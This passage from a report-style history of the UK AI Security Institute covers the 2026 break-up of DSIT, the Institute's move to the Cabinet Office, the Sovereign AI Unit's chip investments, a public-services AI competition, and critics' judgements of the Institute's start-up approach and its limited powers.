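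The Institute also began a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took this as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that such systems could threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. The warning is fair as applied to military AI but less convincing as a criticism of the Institute, because testers can work with defence scientists to find weaknesses in a model without recommending that the armed forces use it.

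### The break-up of DSIT

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, less than three and a half years after Sunak created it. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the Institute, AI strategy and public sector AI adoption would move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister. According to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026), the business department took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure. Seven weeks after the announcement, some policies still had no department and some staff did not know where they would work.

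The table shows who has been responsible for the Taskforce's three original jobs.

| Job | To 1 November 2023 | From 2 November 2023 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and evaluation | The Taskforce, in DSIT | The Institute, in DSIT | The Institute, in the Cabinet Office |
| AI in the public sector | The Taskforce, in DSIT | DSIT policy officials | Mainly the Cabinet Office |
| British AI capability | The Taskforce, in DSIT | DSIT policy officials | Mainly the business department |

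The move took the Institute out of a ministry that was responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Being part of that ministry had been one of the better reasons to doubt the Institute's neutrality. But the Cabinet Office now has to persuade the whole civil service to use AI, so two jobs that ministers had separated in 2023 ended up in the same ministry again.

Burnham also created a body called the AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. It is separate from the Institute and leads the government's overall AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and public services. Its purpose is closer to the one ministers described in April 2023 than to that of the team Hogarth built.

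Hogarth is still the Institute's chair. Its director is now Henry de Zoete, a technology investor who used to advise the Prime Minister on AI. In September 2026 Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as the Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser because of personal circumstances. She was appointed the Institute's Vice-Chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At the end of November the Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, which had been abolished four months earlier.

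### Sovereign AI

The government took longer to set up a separate organisation for British AI capability. The June 2025 Spending Review provided up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, about twice what it gave the Institute. The unit's fund buys shares in British AI companies through a government-owned company. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament that he would judge the fund by whether important firms grew and stayed in Britain, and by how much private money it attracted.

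An independent committee makes most of the fund's investment decisions "with delegated authority" from the company's board. Ministers had also promised the Taskforce delegated authority, but it probably never received it. The fund had a better case for having such authority, since an investor who waits months for approval may lose the deal.

The fund's investments also show how the meaning of "sovereign capability" has changed. In November 2026 it backed Fractile, a firm in Bristol and London that develops AI chips, as the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced. Designing a chip is much cheaper than building the kind of factory Camrose ruled out in 2023. A minister told the Lords, in a debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, that the aim was to have technologies "that no one else can do without", and cited a £1.1 billion plan for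 AI hardware. On this view, Britain needs something to bargain with more than it needs independence. If American AI companies relied on British chips, ministers would have more to offer the next time the US government wanted to keep a new model from British testers. Britain is a long way from that position, and a young chip company may well fail.

The government also revived its public services plan. On 31 August 2026 it opened the first competitions in a £100 million scheme that lets public bodies become early customers of British AI start-ups, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. It asked for AI systems to make the NHS more productive, cut the cost of computing, connect data across the armed forces, and test the security of AI agents. Start-ups can receive some of the money upfront and keep the intellectual property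 they create.

Ministers announced the same sum in April 2023 for a very similar purpose. They expected the first pilots within six months, but the competitions opened after forty months. The competitions are for demonstrations, so hospitals will not have the finished products for some time. Public services lost the only team that had been set a deadline, but the delay does not prove that the Taskforce was wrong to put safety first. Healey added £60 million to the fund that October, long before anyone could know how its investments would turn out.

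### Judgements of the start-up approach

In May 2024, Hogarth looked back on the Institute's first year and was pleased with the organisation. He called it "a startup inside the government" and argued that officials could keep pace with AI only by releasing work quickly and improving it. The Institute still describes itself similarly, as combining the government's authority with the private sector's expertise and agility.

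Speed is the best argument for this approach. After a trip to Brussels in late 2023, a minister told MPs that the European Union's AI Office would not be fully working for two to three years, while Britain already had its taskforce, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU, because the AI Office had to prepare to enforce a law, which takes longer than arranging tests with willing companies. But Britain had researchers studying frontier models within months, when most governments had none.

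It is less clear how much of this success came from behaving like a start-up. The Institute also had advantages that start-ups lack, including advice from intelligence officials, a Prime Minister who wanted it to succeed and several years of promised funding, and it never had to find a paying customer. A new government agency with the same money and support, but less talk of start-ups, might have done nearly as well if it had been allowed to hire as quickly.

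The start-up approach suits dealings with Parliament less well, because a public body that wants to be accountable cannot choose which meetings are worth its time. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the Institute for an inquiry into AI and work. The request was not confirmed until September, though Burnham was breaking up DSIT at the time, which may explain some of the delay. The Institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament.

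Other critics think the Institute has too little power. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons in 2026 that its pre-release analysis of models had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Parallel Parliament). The Institute could not have stopped Grok's release whatever its tests had found, so this is mainly a criticism of the limits that ministers set in 2023. The harm also depends on which features a company adds after testing and how it enforces its own rules once millions of people are using the product.

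Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked that October whether the Institute was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but thought it was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Part of the difficulty is that the Institute was built to cooperate with companies. A body that could block a release would need published rules, an appeals process and evidence that would stand up in court. These would take time to develop and remove much of the freedom that let Hogarth move quickly in 2023.
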